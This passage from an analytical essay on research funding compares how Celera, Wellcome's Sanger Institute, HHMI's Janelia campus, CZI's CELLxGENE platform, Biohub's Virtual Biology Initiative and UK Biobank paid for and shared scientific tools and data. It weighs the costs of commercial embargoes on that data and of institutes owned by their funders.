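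The opposing view is that Celera deserves credit for the speed of the public project. The project was originally due to finish in 2005, and a British minister was still giving Parliament that date in July 1998 (Hansard's *Human genome sequencing*). Two months later, the project's leaders promised a draft by 2001 and moved the target for the finished sequence up to 2003. When they moved the draft's target date up again in 1999, they attributed the change to efficient and accurate work in the pilot phase. Some researchers thought competition with the private sector was also responsible, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Human Genome Project ahead of schedule*.

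Sulston and Waterston had already argued in the mid-1990s that gradual improvements could finish sequencing the human genome before 2005. Celera and the public project also bought the same new machine, which could run around the clock. A division of Perkin-Elmer, Celera's backer, made it, but public laboratories could have used it without a race. These facts explain why an earlier date was possible, but not why the public project's leaders changed the schedule within months of Celera's announcement, after keeping the same target for eight years.

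Competition therefore probably brought the draft forward, and may also have hastened Wellcome's decision to spend more. This is consistent with Wellcome's claim. The public centres could respond quickly because Wellcome had its own endowment and could commit £110m while Congress was still preparing hearings.

### What Celera's restrictions cost

The two projects published their drafts in February 2001. For the next two years, Celera controlled access to any gene it had sequenced and the public project had not. Academics could use the data for free in non-commercial research but could not redistribute it. Anyone with a commercial use needed a licence, and drug companies reportedly paid $5m to $15m a year for access. Customers paid even though they knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003.

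The economist Heidi Williams used this episode to test whether restrictions on one discovery hold back later ones. In *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (2012), she identified 1,682 genes that Celera had held, about 6% of the 27,882 in her data. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of the Celera genes had a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

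This comparison may exaggerate the effect. The public project had deliberately targeted some genes of known medical value, which left Celera with less promising ones. When Williams accounted for how many papers scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the gap shrank to between 20% and 30% of the average.

She then followed the same genes over time. After a gene entered the public domain, research on it increased in the first year and stayed higher. A gene's fixed qualities, such as its medical importance, cannot explain that change.

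Williams's last test compared Celera's genes only with one another. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier publications about a gene did not predict which year it was resequenced. Once the 2003 genes were free, they attracted about as much new research as the 2002 genes, but knowledge about them was still behind years later. Williams could not rule out that each extra year under Celera's control had permanently set research on a gene back by a year.

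From the simple comparison, she calculated that the restrictions led to about 1,400 fewer papers and 40 fewer diagnostic tests. Those are probably overestimates, since the comparison does not correct for Celera's genes being less promising, but her other two analyses also found that the restrictions held research back. She suggests that companies struggled to agree on licences, partly because Celera may not have known how much it would cost another company to develop a diagnostic test from one of Celera's genes.

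Williams's results are evidence against commercial restrictions lasting one or two years. She did not test the 24-hour rule, so her results do not show whether daily release is better than monthly release. She also did not try to judge whether the world would have been better off without Celera. If the company made the whole genome available sooner, that gain could outweigh the losses on 6% of genes.

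### What the institute did next

Sulston stepped down in 2000, when the centre had about 500 staff (Sanger Centre, *Wellcome Trust Announces Major Investment in Genome Bioinformatics*, 2000). His successor, Allan Bradley, had a five-year plan worth £300m, more than Wellcome's entire £205m commitment to the human genome. The institute would study what genes do, investigate the genetics of cancer, and sequence the genomes of other animals, including the mouse and the zebrafish (Aldridge, *Sanger Institute looks to the future*, 2001).

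The change was gradual at first. The institute set aside about £21m for new projects, a third of its £63.3m for the coming year. It still had to finish the human sequence, which the public project declared complete in 2003 with about 92% of the genome read, the most the technology of the time allowed. The institute also changed its name to the Wellcome Trust Sanger Institute to reflect its size and its ties to the funder (yourgenome's *Timeline*).

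If Wellcome had closed the institute at that point and opened the money to competition, it would have broken up a team that had spent ten years learning to run a production line, just as biologists were asking for more genomes. The institute has since led the first sequencing of hundreds of species, according to the Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Our History*. That work used the same skills, machines and software as the human genome, so there was a good case for keeping the institute open.

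A smaller institute that only sequenced DNA would have kept those skills for less money. The case for adding research programmes is weaker because universities can also study cancer and gene function, although some experiments on thousands of genes at once may need a large facility. The new programmes also gave the institute a conflict of interest. The laboratories that sequenced the worm had refrained from using their data before others could, but an institute with its own cancer researchers has a reason to let them use the data first.

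Ownership also makes the institute harder to close, because Wellcome would have to shut down its own subsidiary, whereas Sloan can leave SDSS by declining to pay for another phase. The campus, which also houses the European Bioinformatics Institute and other organisations, employed about 400 people in 1994 and now employs more than 2,600 (Wellcome Genome Campus' *History*). Business Weekly's *Wellcome Sanger Institute pursues fresh frontiers to build on rich genomics legacy* reported in 2025 that the site would grow from 125 acres to 440. Wellcome still supports the institute, but neither its history nor the campus's gives the institute's current budget or describes how Wellcome reviews its work.

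A five-year plan at least gives the funder a set date to reconsider. Each time, Wellcome could ask whether it would build the institute today for the proposed work if it did not already own one. In 2001, the answer for work on the mouse genome would probably have been yes. The case for cancer research was less clear, and Wellcome could have tested it by letting university groups compete for part of the £21m.

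## What happens when a funder builds the tools itself, as HHMI did at Janelia?

Wellcome founded its institute to sequence DNA, but HHMI broke ground on its Janelia campus in 2003, a year before it chose what the scientists there would study. It already wanted biologists to work beside the people who built their instruments.

### Why HHMI wanted a campus

In 1999, Thomas Cech, who was about to become HHMI's president, sketched a plan for Janelia on a napkin with the geneticist Gerald Rubin and another colleague at a restaurant in Boulder, Colorado. According to Janelia's own history, HHMI's leaders thought that too few scientists were building new research tools, and that experienced scientists had too few places where they could do experiments instead of managing them.

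Rubin, who became Janelia's first director, blamed universities and grant committees. In HHMI's announcement of the campus's opening in 2006, he said reviewers were conservative and grants came up for review every three to five years, which made risky projects hard to take on. Universities also kept the disciplines apart. Companies could form small mixed teams but had to make something they could sell.

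HHMI needed a campus even though its investigators already had long and flexible funding, because they were scattered across more than 70 institutions and their departments did not always reward joint work. An employer with no departments can more easily hire a chemist, an engineer and a neuroscientist to work on the same microscope.

*Looking back and looking forward at Janelia*, a 2019 review of the campus by Rubin and Erin O'Shea, now HHMI's president, says that the alternative in 2001 was to raise the number of HHMI investigators from 300 to 360. Early budgets suggest that Janelia cost about as much as those 60 investigators would have. Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment* reported that HHMI was spending $470m a year on its investigators, or about $1.5m each. At that price, Janelia's $80m annual budget would have paid for about 53 more. Rubin told the magazine that the $500m spent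 on building the campus could have funded "another dozen people", which is about right if HHMI had invested the money and spent 3.5% of it a year.

### Small groups and shared staff

Rubin copied much of Janelia's design from Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, and from the Medical Research Council's laboratory in Cambridge, where Sulston mapped the worm's genome. Both kept research groups small, expected senior scientists to do experiments, and paid for all the work themselves.

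Janelia at first limited groups to six people. Rubin reasoned that a person can interact meaningfully with only about 20 others, so the members of a 20-person laboratory have little reason to talk to anyone outside it. In 2019, Janelia's 41 laboratories had 190 people in total, an average of fewer than five each.

Groups this small depend on shared staff. Janelia lists 20 support teams for work such as electron microscopy, scientific computing and animal care. Rubin and O'Shea estimate that a leader with two staff at Janelia has the equivalent of a university group of five.

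Nobody at Janelia has tenure. Its advertisement for group leaders, which closed to applications in November 2025, offered them up to ten years, with a review after five. HHMI pays for all their research, and they do not teach or apply for outside grants. This suits a scientist who wants to spend six years on a difficult instrument, but it makes that scientist depend entirely on one funder.

A small laboratory could show that a new sensor worked, but could not always turn it into a product that hundreds of others could rely on. Janelia therefore set up project teams of staff scientists who take a promising tool from a laboratory and test, improve and distribute it. Rubin and O'Shea say that universities rarely do this because of their career structures and how they are funded.

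### What the campus costs

Russo's *New center for biomedical technology* reported that HHMI originally planned a ten-year, $500m programme, with construction finished by mid-2005. The campus opened in October 2006, more than a year late. By then, the facility alone had cost $500m, according to Weir's *Janelia Farm staffing up*.

In a brochure from around 2020, Janelia gave its operating budget as $130m a year and its staff as about 600. Ignoring inflation, annual operating costs had risen from 16% of the construction cost when the campus was new to 26%. Even at the lower rate, running Janelia for a little over six years would have cost HHMI as much as building it.

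HHMI also has to keep investing in the buildings. In 2022 it issued $160m of bonds to refinance debt and to renovate and expand Janelia, and about $67m of the proceeds remained in a restricted account in August 2025. HHMI has to pay these costs alone, because the few outside grants it has accepted for Janelia were for particular research.

### How a sensor reached other laboratories

To learn how a brain controls behaviour, neuroscientists need to see which neurons are active and when. Electrodes can record this, but each one picks up only the cells near it. Calcium rushes into a neuron when it fires. A family of proteins called GCaMP glow more brightly when they bind calcium, so they can show the activity of many neurons at once under a microscope. Researchers in Japan made the first GCaMP in 2001, before Janelia existed, but early versions were too dim for many experiments.

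A Janelia project team called GENIE works to improve these sensors. Its staff mostly specialize in protein engineering and rapid testing, not neuroscience. They change the protein's building blocks, run many variants through the same tests, and keep the ones that glow more brightly or respond faster. A university laboratory would struggle to keep this up for years, because a doctoral student gets little credit for testing the hundredth variant. At Janelia, the neuroscientists who will use the sensor work in the same building and can report problems before anyone else receives it.

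The team then puts the gene in a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and deposits it with Addgene, a non-profit repository. Addgene sends copies to laboratories that ask for them. The laboratories put the gene into their own animals, whose neurons then make the sensor. By 2019 Addgene had distributed more than 4,800 GCaMP plasmids from Janelia, and other scientists had cited the three main papers more than 3,600 times.

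Other tools were distributed differently. Janelia gave more than 5,600 samples of its fluorescent dyes to over 900 laboratories, and companies now sell versions of them. A stock centre in Bloomington, Indiana, has sent Janelia's genetically modified fruit flies to 1,500 laboratories. The centre has to keep the flies alive and breeding, whereas plasmids can be stored in a freezer. In each case HHMI paid for the invention, and another organisation took over at least some of the cost of supplying it. Janelia could give the first copies away because it did not need the income.

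### Wiring maps and borrowed microscopes

Janelia also produces connectomes, which are maps of the connections between neurons. Its staff photograph thin layers of a brain with electron microscopes and use software to trace each cell from one image to the next. In 2024 a consortium led from Princeton University used images taken at Janelia to map a whole adult fruit fly brain, with about 54.5 million connections. Janelia (2025) announced a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons.

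A scientist who has found a neuron involved in courtship, for example, can use these maps to look up which neurons it connects to and decide what to test next. The maps do not show when a neuron fires. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes a project with Harvard and Google in which researchers recorded a young zebrafish's brain activity as it behaved, then mapped the wiring of the same brain.

A microscope is harder to share than a map or a plasmid. At Janelia's Advanced Imaging Center, outside scientists can use four microscopes free of charge, some of which no company sells yet. Because they come to the campus, the people who built the instruments can help them, and Janelia learns how the instruments perform on unfamiliar samples. Four microscopes can serve only a limited number of visitors, so Janelia also gives detailed plans to scientists who want to build their own copies. By 2019 it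 had granted more than 270 licences for research or open hardware, and four designs had reached the market or were on their way there. Users have to pay for a commercial version, but the manufacturer has a reason to repair it and answer questions.

### Would it have happened anyway?

On the day Janelia opened, HHMI set out how it would judge the campus. Rubin proposed a "deletion test": would science look substantially different 20 years later without Janelia's contributions? The 20 years ended in October 2026.

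In 2019 Rubin and O'Shea were confident that Janelia had done work nobody else would have done in the same period. The distribution figures partly support them, since thousands of laboratories would not have asked for tools they had no use for. But GCaMP already existed, and other groups might have improved it too, though more slowly. Janelia therefore deserves credit for the years saved and for any better quality, not for every experiment that used the sensor.

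The deletion test also doesn't account for how else HHMI could have spent the money. A campus costing more than $80m a year should change science noticeably, but so should the 60 additional HHMI investigators the same money could fund. Rubin and O'Shea give citation and distribution counts for Janelia but no matching figures for university laboratories with the same budget. They thought it would take another decade for the importance of the tools to become clear, and that comparing Janelia with academic laboratories would be difficult even then.

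A fair comparison would have to credit Janelia for the time it saved other laboratories, which a count of its own papers would miss. It would also have to allow for recruitment, since Janelia chose its first seven group leaders from more than 300 applicants, and those seven might have done well anywhere. Without that comparison, the evidence shows that Janelia made useful tools, but not that it was a better investment than the investigators HHMI might have hired instead.

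### The 15-year promise

Rubin and O'Shea noticed that Janelia was slowly becoming more like a university. Its scientists wanted to continue successful programmes and build individual reputations, and they took fewer risks. In 2017 Janelia decided to support each research area for about 15 years and then replace it. If an area succeeded, other funders would by then want to take it over.

They gave a good reason for fixing the period in advance. They wrote that nobody could tell, as it was happening, that Janelia's contribution to a field had stopped being worth the cost. A deadline would force a change without anyone having to make that judgement.

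Janelia's *About Us* lists the two programmes that followed. Mechanistic Cognitive Neuroscience, begun in 2019, studies how the brain makes thought possible. 4D Cellular Physiology, begun in 2022, studies how cells work together in organs and tissues. Under the 15-year plan, they would have run until about 2034 and 2037, respectively.

### The change of June 2026

In June 2026 Janelia announced that it would focus on *Danionella*, a tiny fish with transparent skin and no bone over the top of its brain. A week later, McMurray (2026), in *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project*, reported that Janelia was also closing both 15-year programmes and phasing out projects that use rodents.

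Six to eight rodent laboratories must close or move. Their leaders have about three years to finish their projects and find new posts. Janelia plans to give each of them a further $1m to help with the transition, and it offered other laboratories the chance to change their research to fit the new plan. The changes do not affect HHMI's investigators at universities.

The fish would let researchers watch every neuron in an adult animal's brain while it behaves. Zebrafish are transparent only as larvae, when they have about 80,000 neurons. An adult *Danionella* has about 650,000, roughly four times as many as Janelia counted in the male fly. Texas Public Radio's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026) reports that Janelia will triple its fish space to 6,000 square feet and that it expects the number of scientists working on the species to rise from about ten to 100 or more.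 They will have to map the brain's wiring and find ways to record from the fish as they swim freely, because scientists now often hold them still.

Such recordings will produce more data than people can examine without help. Janelia is therefore developing an "AI-in-the-loop" system to suggest hypotheses, help design experiments and interpret the results. This builds on AI@HHMI, a ten-year, $500m programme launched in 2024. Scientists employed by HHMI propose projects, and the ones HHMI selects are carried out at Janelia with Janelia's AI specialists and engineers. Impala's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, a copy of HHMI's tax-filing text, records six projects announced in the 2025 financial year. If the $500m were spread evenly, the programme would cost $50m a year, more than a third of Janelia's operating budget around 2020.

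Janelia will test the new methods on fruit flies and larval zebrafish. Nelson Spruston, its executive director, told McMurray that it was too early to know whether work on those animals would end too.

### Rubin's test and the scientists' complaint

Rubin, now Janelia's head of biology, called the change a "major course correction". He said the scientists in both programmes were first-rate, but their work did not meet the standard that "if they weren't doing it at Janelia, it wouldn't happen".

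This test is narrower than the one he proposed in 2006, which was how much difference the campus had made to science. Judging work by whether it needs Janelia makes sense for a funder that already pays hundreds of scientists at universities. Plenty of other laboratories study mice. Philippe Mourrain, a Stanford professor who works with *Danionella*, agreed that neuroscience relies too much on mice.

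The fish project may pass Rubin's test, since few other institutions could put 100 people on a species that biologists identified only in 2021. But that does not make it worthwhile, and Nick Steinmetz, a neurobiologist at the University of Washington, described it as a "niche topic of uncertain value" at a time when scientists are short of money. Rubin concedes that it might fail (Hamilton, 2026, *Why a brain research lab is switching from fruit flies to tiny fish*). O'Shea would be delighted if, in ten years, scientists understood one complex behaviour, such as schooling.

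Two scientists who must leave told McMurray anonymously that they felt betrayed. One, a group leader in the cognitive neuroscience programme, said Janelia had broken its promises of long-term stability. The group leader said four or five years is enough time to set up a difficult experiment, but not to turn it into papers that another employer will recognise.

Janelia's own policies make this worse, because it told group leaders not to worry about publishing often and barred them from outside funding. University hiring committees will now compare them with people who have had grants and published steadily. The three years and the $1m will help, but neither gives them a comparable record.

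HHMI may not have broken any contract, because group leaders work on five-year renewable terms and nobody has tenure. But Janelia had advertised 15-year programmes, and a scientist deciding whether to give up a university post could reasonably have relied on that. The 2019 plan also warned against judging a field's remaining value while the work was still going on, which is what HHMI's leaders did seven years later. Their judgement may have been correct, but the fixed term was meant to make it unnecessary.

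HHMI could have afforded to keep eight rodent laboratories from 2029 until 2034. Janelia's annual budget of $130m, divided among its roughly 45 group leaders, comes to just under $3m each, including shared services. At that rate, the eight laboratories would have cost about $115m over the five years, while HHMI spends more than $1bn every year. Keeping them would also have taken up space and staff that Janelia wants for fish research, but HHMI could have accepted that for people it had asked to take on long, risky projects.

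### When it makes sense to build in-house

Building in-house suits a tool that needs several kinds of specialist, years of testing and close contact with its users. HHMI could employ a sensor team for as long as the sensors kept improving, without its members having to find the next grant. HHMI also had a legal reason to prefer its own laboratories, because it must carry out research itself and their spending counts towards that requirement. A funder that only wants to keep a finished software library working has much less reason to build a campus.

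Outsiders have little power over a campus like Janelia. SDSS members can vote on the survey's direction or stop paying. Janelia says it has an advisory committee, but the director chairs it and it meets only twice a year. HHMI had no other funder to persuade, so it could choose *Danionella* quickly, and nobody outside could make it keep to the 15-year schedule.

Wellcome's ownership made the Sanger Institute harder to close. HHMI kept its Janelia campus but replaced much of the research there, so ownership protected the buildings more than the researchers. The tools were safer still, because many copies were already outside Janelia. A laboratory that uses GCaMP in mice can still order it from Addgene, though GENIE may find it harder to test the next version in rodents once Janelia's rodent scientists have gone.

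## How did Chan Zuckerberg fund the Human Cell Atlas and its data platform?

The Human Cell Atlas is an international collaboration, founded in 2016, that aims to map all the cells in the human body. HHMI could send other laboratories a finished sensor to use as they liked, but groups contributing to the atlas had to describe their results in the same way before anyone could combine them. CZI gave the atlas grants, and CZI's engineers built most of CELLxGENE (pronounced "cell by gene"), a free website where biologists share data about individual cells.

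### What single-cell sequencing measures

A liver cell and a neuron carry the same genes but use different ones. To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA, so its RNA shows which genes are active. Older methods measured the RNA from a whole piece of tissue, which gave only an average. Suppose one cell in 100 holds 50 copies of a gene's RNA and the others hold none. The average is half a copy per cell, the same as if half the cells held one copy each. Single-cell sequencing counts each cell's RNA separately, so it can tell these two cases apart.

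The result is a very large table, with a row for each cell, a column for each gene and a count in each box. Other scientists can't do much with the counts unless they also know what kind of cell each row describes, which tissue it came from and whether the donor was ill. Laboratories may label the same kind of cell "T cell", "T lymphocyte" or an abbreviation of their own, and a program searching for one term will miss the others. *CZ CELLxGENE Discover* (Abdulla, Aevermann and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that only 25% of public datasets describe each cell well enough for others to reuse them.

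### Grants and engineers

CZI began with pilot grants, then funded groups of laboratories that it called seed networks. It also supplied engineers for the atlas's shared data platform. Biohub (2026) lists the atlas among the projects it has supported over the past decade, but does not give the amount. The Independent's *Zuckerberg, Chan shift bulk of philanthropy to science* puts the couple's donations to basic science since 2016 at $4bn, only part of which could have gone to the atlas.

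The atlas has several funders, and by 2026 it had more than 3,900 members at over 1,700 institutions. Wellcome and the NIH had dictated terms to laboratories in the genome project, but no funder could do that with so many laboratories, so CZI had to offer them a platform they would choose to use.

CZI built CELLxGENE mainly with its own staff. The paper describing it has 53 authors, nearly three-quarters of whom worked at CZI. Most of the others were at Stanford or the Wellcome Sanger Institute.

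CZI also continued to pay for new data. The Billion Cells Project, launched in 2025, coordinates 17 projects at universities and institutes in the United States, Switzerland and Singapore, with two sequencing companies as partners.

### How CELLxGENE makes datasets comparable

A contributor starts by emailing CELLxGENE's curators, who open a private page for the study. The page has a permanent, hard-to-guess address, so journal reviewers can see the data before publication. The contributor then supplies the raw counts, a label for every cell, and at least one two-dimensional map that places similar cells near each other, since CELLxGENE does not do this analysis itself.

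It accepts a dataset only if the contributor has filled in 11 required fields of metadata, the information that describes the data. Ten cover such things as the cell's type, tissue and organism, the laboratory method, and the donor's sex, stage of life, disease and self-reported ethnicity. The eleventh marks whether this is the primary copy of the cell's data or a repeat. The team chose the fields that scientists most need when they combine studies, and kept the list short to avoid discouraging contributors. Contributors can add any other information they think useful.

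Contributors have to fill in many fields with terms from standard vocabularies. For cell types, they use the Cell Ontology, which arranges the types as a tree. A B cell is a kind of lymphocyte, for example, so a scientist who is not sure that a cell is a B cell can label it a lymphocyte. *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* points out that this lets contributors be accurate even when they cannot be specific. When CELLxGENE calculates an average for lymphocytes, it includes the B cells too.

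The curators work through each submission with the contributor instead of copying data from other archives. This is slower, but the person who did the experiment is less likely to misread the labels. Every six months the team looks for ways to improve the rules, and after each change it updates the older datasets to match, sometimes by curating them again. Each new dataset therefore adds a little work to every later revision.

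Biologists who don't write code can browse the collection by tissue, disease or cell type, download whole datasets, or open one in a viewer that handles up to 4.3 million cells. Programmers can use a service called Census to get, for example, every human lung cell from all the studies it covers with a single request. Census sends the data in small pieces, so an ordinary laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory can run some calculations across 65 million cells.

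Another tool compares a gene's activity across the collection. Since machines read more RNA from some cells than from others, the tool first rescales each cell's counts to a total of 10,000, then takes the natural logarithm of each rescaled count plus one. If ten of the 5,000 molecules read from a cell come from one gene, that is 20 per 10,000, so the gene's value is ln(21), or about 3.04. The value is the same if 40 of 20,000 molecules come from that gene.

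### Two platforms for one atlas

CELLxGENE takes tables of counts but not the raw sequence behind them. Raw sequence can identify a donor, so some studies restrict it to approved researchers. By leaving it out, CELLxGENE can make results from those studies public. But a scientist who wants to redo the analysis from the beginning has to find the sequence elsewhere, so CELLxGENE could not have replaced every archive the atlas needed.

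The two platforms overlap in the finished tables. Abdulla and colleagues report that the atlas has adopted CELLxGENE's metadata rules and uses the site as a primary place to share data, even though the atlas has its own data platform. They do not say how much engineering the two projects duplicated. The common rules at least spare contributors from describing the same cells in two different ways.

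CELLxGENE also took data from anyone who met its standards, regardless of who had paid for the experiment. Two other large American programmes, one on the brain and one on tumours, also share data there. Building a shared platform was probably a better use of CZI's engineers than building one for the atlas alone, because a scientist studying lung cancer wants every good dataset on lungs, whichever consortium produced it.

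### What scientists have done with the data

On 1 October 2024 CELLxGENE held more than 1,550 datasets covering 449 tissues. The best-known model to use the collection is scGPT, which its developers trained on 33 million cells from it. They used the model to label cell types, combine data from different experiments and predict what happens when a gene is altered. Other groups used the data to build scTab, which also predicts cell types, and to study how ageing can drive a cancer of B cells. Few outsiders could reuse such data while every study had its own format. These examples, which come from CELLxGENE's own developers, are good evidence that they now can, but they don't show how accurate the models are.

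The site's headline count of 169.3 million cells included only 93.6 million different ones. The other 45% were repeats, which arise when one group submits its original data and another submits a study that combines it with other data. A programmer who ignored the field marking primary copies would give some experiments extra weight. Worse, the same cell could end up in both a model's training data and its test data, which would make the model look better than it was.

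The sampling is uneven too. About 63% of the unique cells are human and 32% come from mice. Of the human cells, 62% are from healthy donors, and the rest are spread across 132 diseases. Most of the human cells come from adults whose ethnicity is European or unknown, so a model trained on them may do badly on children or on people of other ancestries. More careful curation can't fix this, because CELLxGENE depends on what laboratories choose to study, but the compulsory fields let anyone see the gaps.

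Batch effects are harder to see. Two laboratories can get different counts from the same kind of cell because they prepared it differently or used different machines, and a model may learn to recognise the laboratory instead of the biology. The CELLxGENE team tested whether averaging over many cells removes the problem. Using five cell types and two sets of genes, they ran ten comparisons between datasets and ten between sequencing methods. They found a significant difference in one of the first ten and four of the second. A test this small can also miss real differences, so the results are only moderately reassuring. The team warns users that the averages may still be distorted, especially for rare cells.

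They also checked the site's automatically generated lists of marker genes, which biologists use to recognise cell types. Across 127 cell types, the lists included on average only 33% of the markers in an established reference. The team blames this partly on noise in the reference, which is plausible, but a biologist would be unwise to rely on the lists alone.

### The Virtual Biology Initiative

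Most of CELLxGENE's data describes cells as scientists found them. To predict what a drug will do, a model also needs data on how cells respond when something changes. Biohub had already joined the Arc Institute and a company, Tahoe Therapeutics, to produce such data from more than 120 million cells, and promised to release it openly. That dataset would be larger than CELLxGENE's entire collection of unique cells in 2024.

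In April 2026 Biohub committed $500m over five years to the Virtual Biology Initiative, which aims to produce enough data for AI models to predict how a cell behaves. Axios' *Zuckerberg-backed Biohub bets $500M on AI biology* (2026) called this a bet that more data and computing will produce more useful models. Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science, says that current datasets contain hundreds of millions of cells and that an accurate model will need billions, and eventually trillions. A trillion is more than 10,000 times the number of unique cells on CELLxGENE in 2024, and curators could not collect that many one study at a time. In R&D World's *CZI and NVIDIA expand virtual cell model collaboration*, Patricia Brennan, who ran CZI's science technology, said that scientists were eager to share their data but that it was hard to get it into consistent forms. A project that plans its experiments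 together can avoid this problem by setting the format before anyone starts.

Only $100m of the $500m is for research outside Biohub. The other $400m pays for Biohub's own work, including new microscopes and tools for altering cells. The couple had shifted their focus towards Biohub in 2025, when Zuckerberg said they could make the biggest difference by developing tools over 10 to 15 years.

In October 2026 Biohub announced that the total had reached $1.8bn. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) gives the parts:

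| Contributor | Amount | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500m | The commitment announced in April |
| US Department of Energy | More than $500m over five years | Laboratory measurement, modelling and computing |
| US National Institutes of Health | More than $500m | Datasets and archives that earlier federal spending paid for |
| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | $300m together | Investment in new technologies and datasets |

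The government had already spent the NIH's share. Excluding that share leaves about $1.3bn, and excluding Biohub's April commitment as well leaves only about $800m that was new in October. Some of the $800m is in kind, since the Department of Energy will draw on supercomputers and X-ray facilities in its national laboratories. Biohub (2026) does not say how much of the department's $500m is extra spending. Exame's *Zuckerberg atrai Google e governo dos EUA para megaprojeto de IA* (2026) also reported that the total was not all new money.

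Old data can still be very valuable, and Biohub will help the NIH standardize its datasets for training AI models, which should cost far less than repeating the experiments. But the partners have promised much less than $1.8bn for new measurements.

### What the companies get

In April Biohub said it would make the data it generated "open and freely available", and mentioned no delay. The October announcement also promised an open resource. But Rives told Reuters that commercial funders can work on the data for an embargo period before it becomes public (*US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*, carried by KSL). *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push* (Constantin, 2026) gives the period as one year, citing Rives's interview with Axios.

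Rives said that the embargo would not apply to government-funded work, and Exame reports that the companies' exclusive year applies to data they develop. If a company and a public agency both contribute to one dataset, it could be hard to decide which parts the embargo covers.

Rives defended the arrangement by saying "we have to have some incentive for commercial players". It is a good trade if the companies would not have paid without a head start, because other scientists then get the data a year late instead of never. The Sky Survey makes the same trade with its member universities. But a university that sees new spectra early mostly gains the chance to publish first, whereas an AI company can train a model during its exclusive year and may keep that model private after the data is open. Williams's findings on Celera's genes are another reason for caution, since those restrictions lasted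 only a year or two.

Biohub may not have needed the money enough to justify these terms. The $300m comes to $60m a year over five years, about 6% of Biohub's annual budget of roughly $1bn. The companies may also bring expertise, and their example may persuade others to join. Still, Zuckerberg runs Meta, so a nonprofit that he and Chan fund has given his company early access to scientific data. Even if Meta paid a fair price, the deal would be easier to defend if Biohub published the terms and let independent scientists decide which datasets the embargo covers.

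The commercially funded data will therefore become open eventually, but it won't be open when the companies first use it. Rives expects the first dataset in about a year. If companies paid for it and the embargo starts on completion, everyone else will have to wait until late 2028. Biohub plans to approach drug companies next, and they will probably ask for the same head start.

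## How can a sensitive resource be shared widely, as UK Biobank tried to do?

CELLxGENE can publish its data partly because it leaves out the raw sequence that might identify a donor. UK Biobank holds both genomes and medical records because it exists to study how people's genes and habits affect their later health. It therefore uses controlled access, where approved researchers can use the data for approved purposes under a contract.

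### What the volunteers gave

About 500,000 people in Britain aged 40 to 69 visited UK Biobank's assessment centres between 2006 and 2010. They answered questions about their health and habits, had their blood pressure and breathing measured, and gave blood, urine and saliva. They also let researchers follow their health through official records of hospital treatment, cancer and death. UK Biobank has since added their genome sequences, and it is scanning the brains, hearts and other organs of 100,000 of them.

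The collection becomes more useful as the volunteers age. *The advantages of UK Biobank's open‐access strategy for health research* (Conroy, Sellors et al., 2019) reports that 4,300 volunteers had developed dementia by 2016 and predicts that 43,400 will have done so by 2026. Ten times as many cases would let researchers look for causes with much weaker effects.

UK Biobank removes names, addresses, exact dates of birth and NHS numbers before researchers see any data, but the remaining details can still identify someone. Dividing 500,000 people by sex and by month and year of birth gives groups of roughly 700. Suppose a man knows that his neighbour took part, and also knows when she was born and the month she had a certain operation. If one volunteer in 1,000 had that operation that month, there is about a 50% chance that only her record fits. He could then read her diagnoses.

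Guardian journalists identified one volunteer in a leaked UK Biobank dataset, according to tportal's *Zdravstveni podaci pola milijuna Britanaca ponuđeni na prodaju na kineskoj Alibabi*. That volunteer was cooperating with them, and in a board review published in June, UK Biobank (2026) says it knows of no one identified without that person's help in 14 years. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone who looked up a neighbour would have no reason to report it. The review found a lack of "hard evidence" on the risk and proposed commissioning research.

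### Who paid

UK Biobank (2024) lists awards of £537.8m, some for work that runs until 2029. The Medical Research Council (MRC) provided 56% of the money and Wellcome 25%.

| Funder | Core | New infrastructure | Enhancements and other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRC | £80.2m | £129.1m | £93.9m | £303.2m |
| Wellcome | £80.0m | – | £52.0m | £132.0m |
| Government departments and agencies | £10.5m | – | £30.8m | £41.3m |
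| British Heart Foundation, Cancer Research UK, Diabetes UK | £11.3m | – | £6.4m | £17.7m |
| CZI, Calico, Eric Schmidt, Ken Griffin, Dementias Platform UK | – | – | £43.6m | £43.6m |
| All | £182.0m | £129.1m | £226.7m | £537.8m |

Core funding paid for recruiting the volunteers and now pays for storing samples and data, keeping in touch with the volunteers and serving researchers. About £60m of it went on recruitment. The other £122m covers 2010 to 2029, an average of just over £6m a year. Most of the infrastructure funding is for a new building in Manchester.

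Enhancements add new kinds of data and attracted most of the later donors. CZI gave £15m towards scanning up to 60,000 volunteers a second time, which lets researchers see how people's organs change. Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Griffin, who founded the investment firm Citadel, gave £8m each for "research capacity", and the government matched their gifts. None of the funders in the table's fifth row paid towards core costs, although a second scan is of little use unless someone keeps the first one usable.

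The resource cost more than the £537.8m, which leaves out sequencing that companies paid for directly. According to UK Biobank, the drug companies Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson helped pay to sequence all 500,000 genomes. Amazon has also contributed cloud storage worth £8m.

### From application to results

A researcher first registers, and UK Biobank checks that they work at an approved research institution. The researcher then describes their project and chooses the data they need. Staff check that the project is health research in the public interest, and pass difficult cases to a committee of the board. UK Biobank publishes a plain summary of every project it approves.

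Before UK Biobank releases the data, the researcher's institution signs a contract, normally for three years, and pays a fee. The institution promises to keep the data secure, not to sell them or pass them on, and to delete its copies when the project ends. In 2019 the fee was set to cover the cost of handling applications, with reductions for students and for researchers in poorer countries.

Researchers must publish their findings and give UK Biobank any new measurements they derive. If one team measures the fat in each volunteer's liver from the scans, the next team can use those figures without repeating the work.

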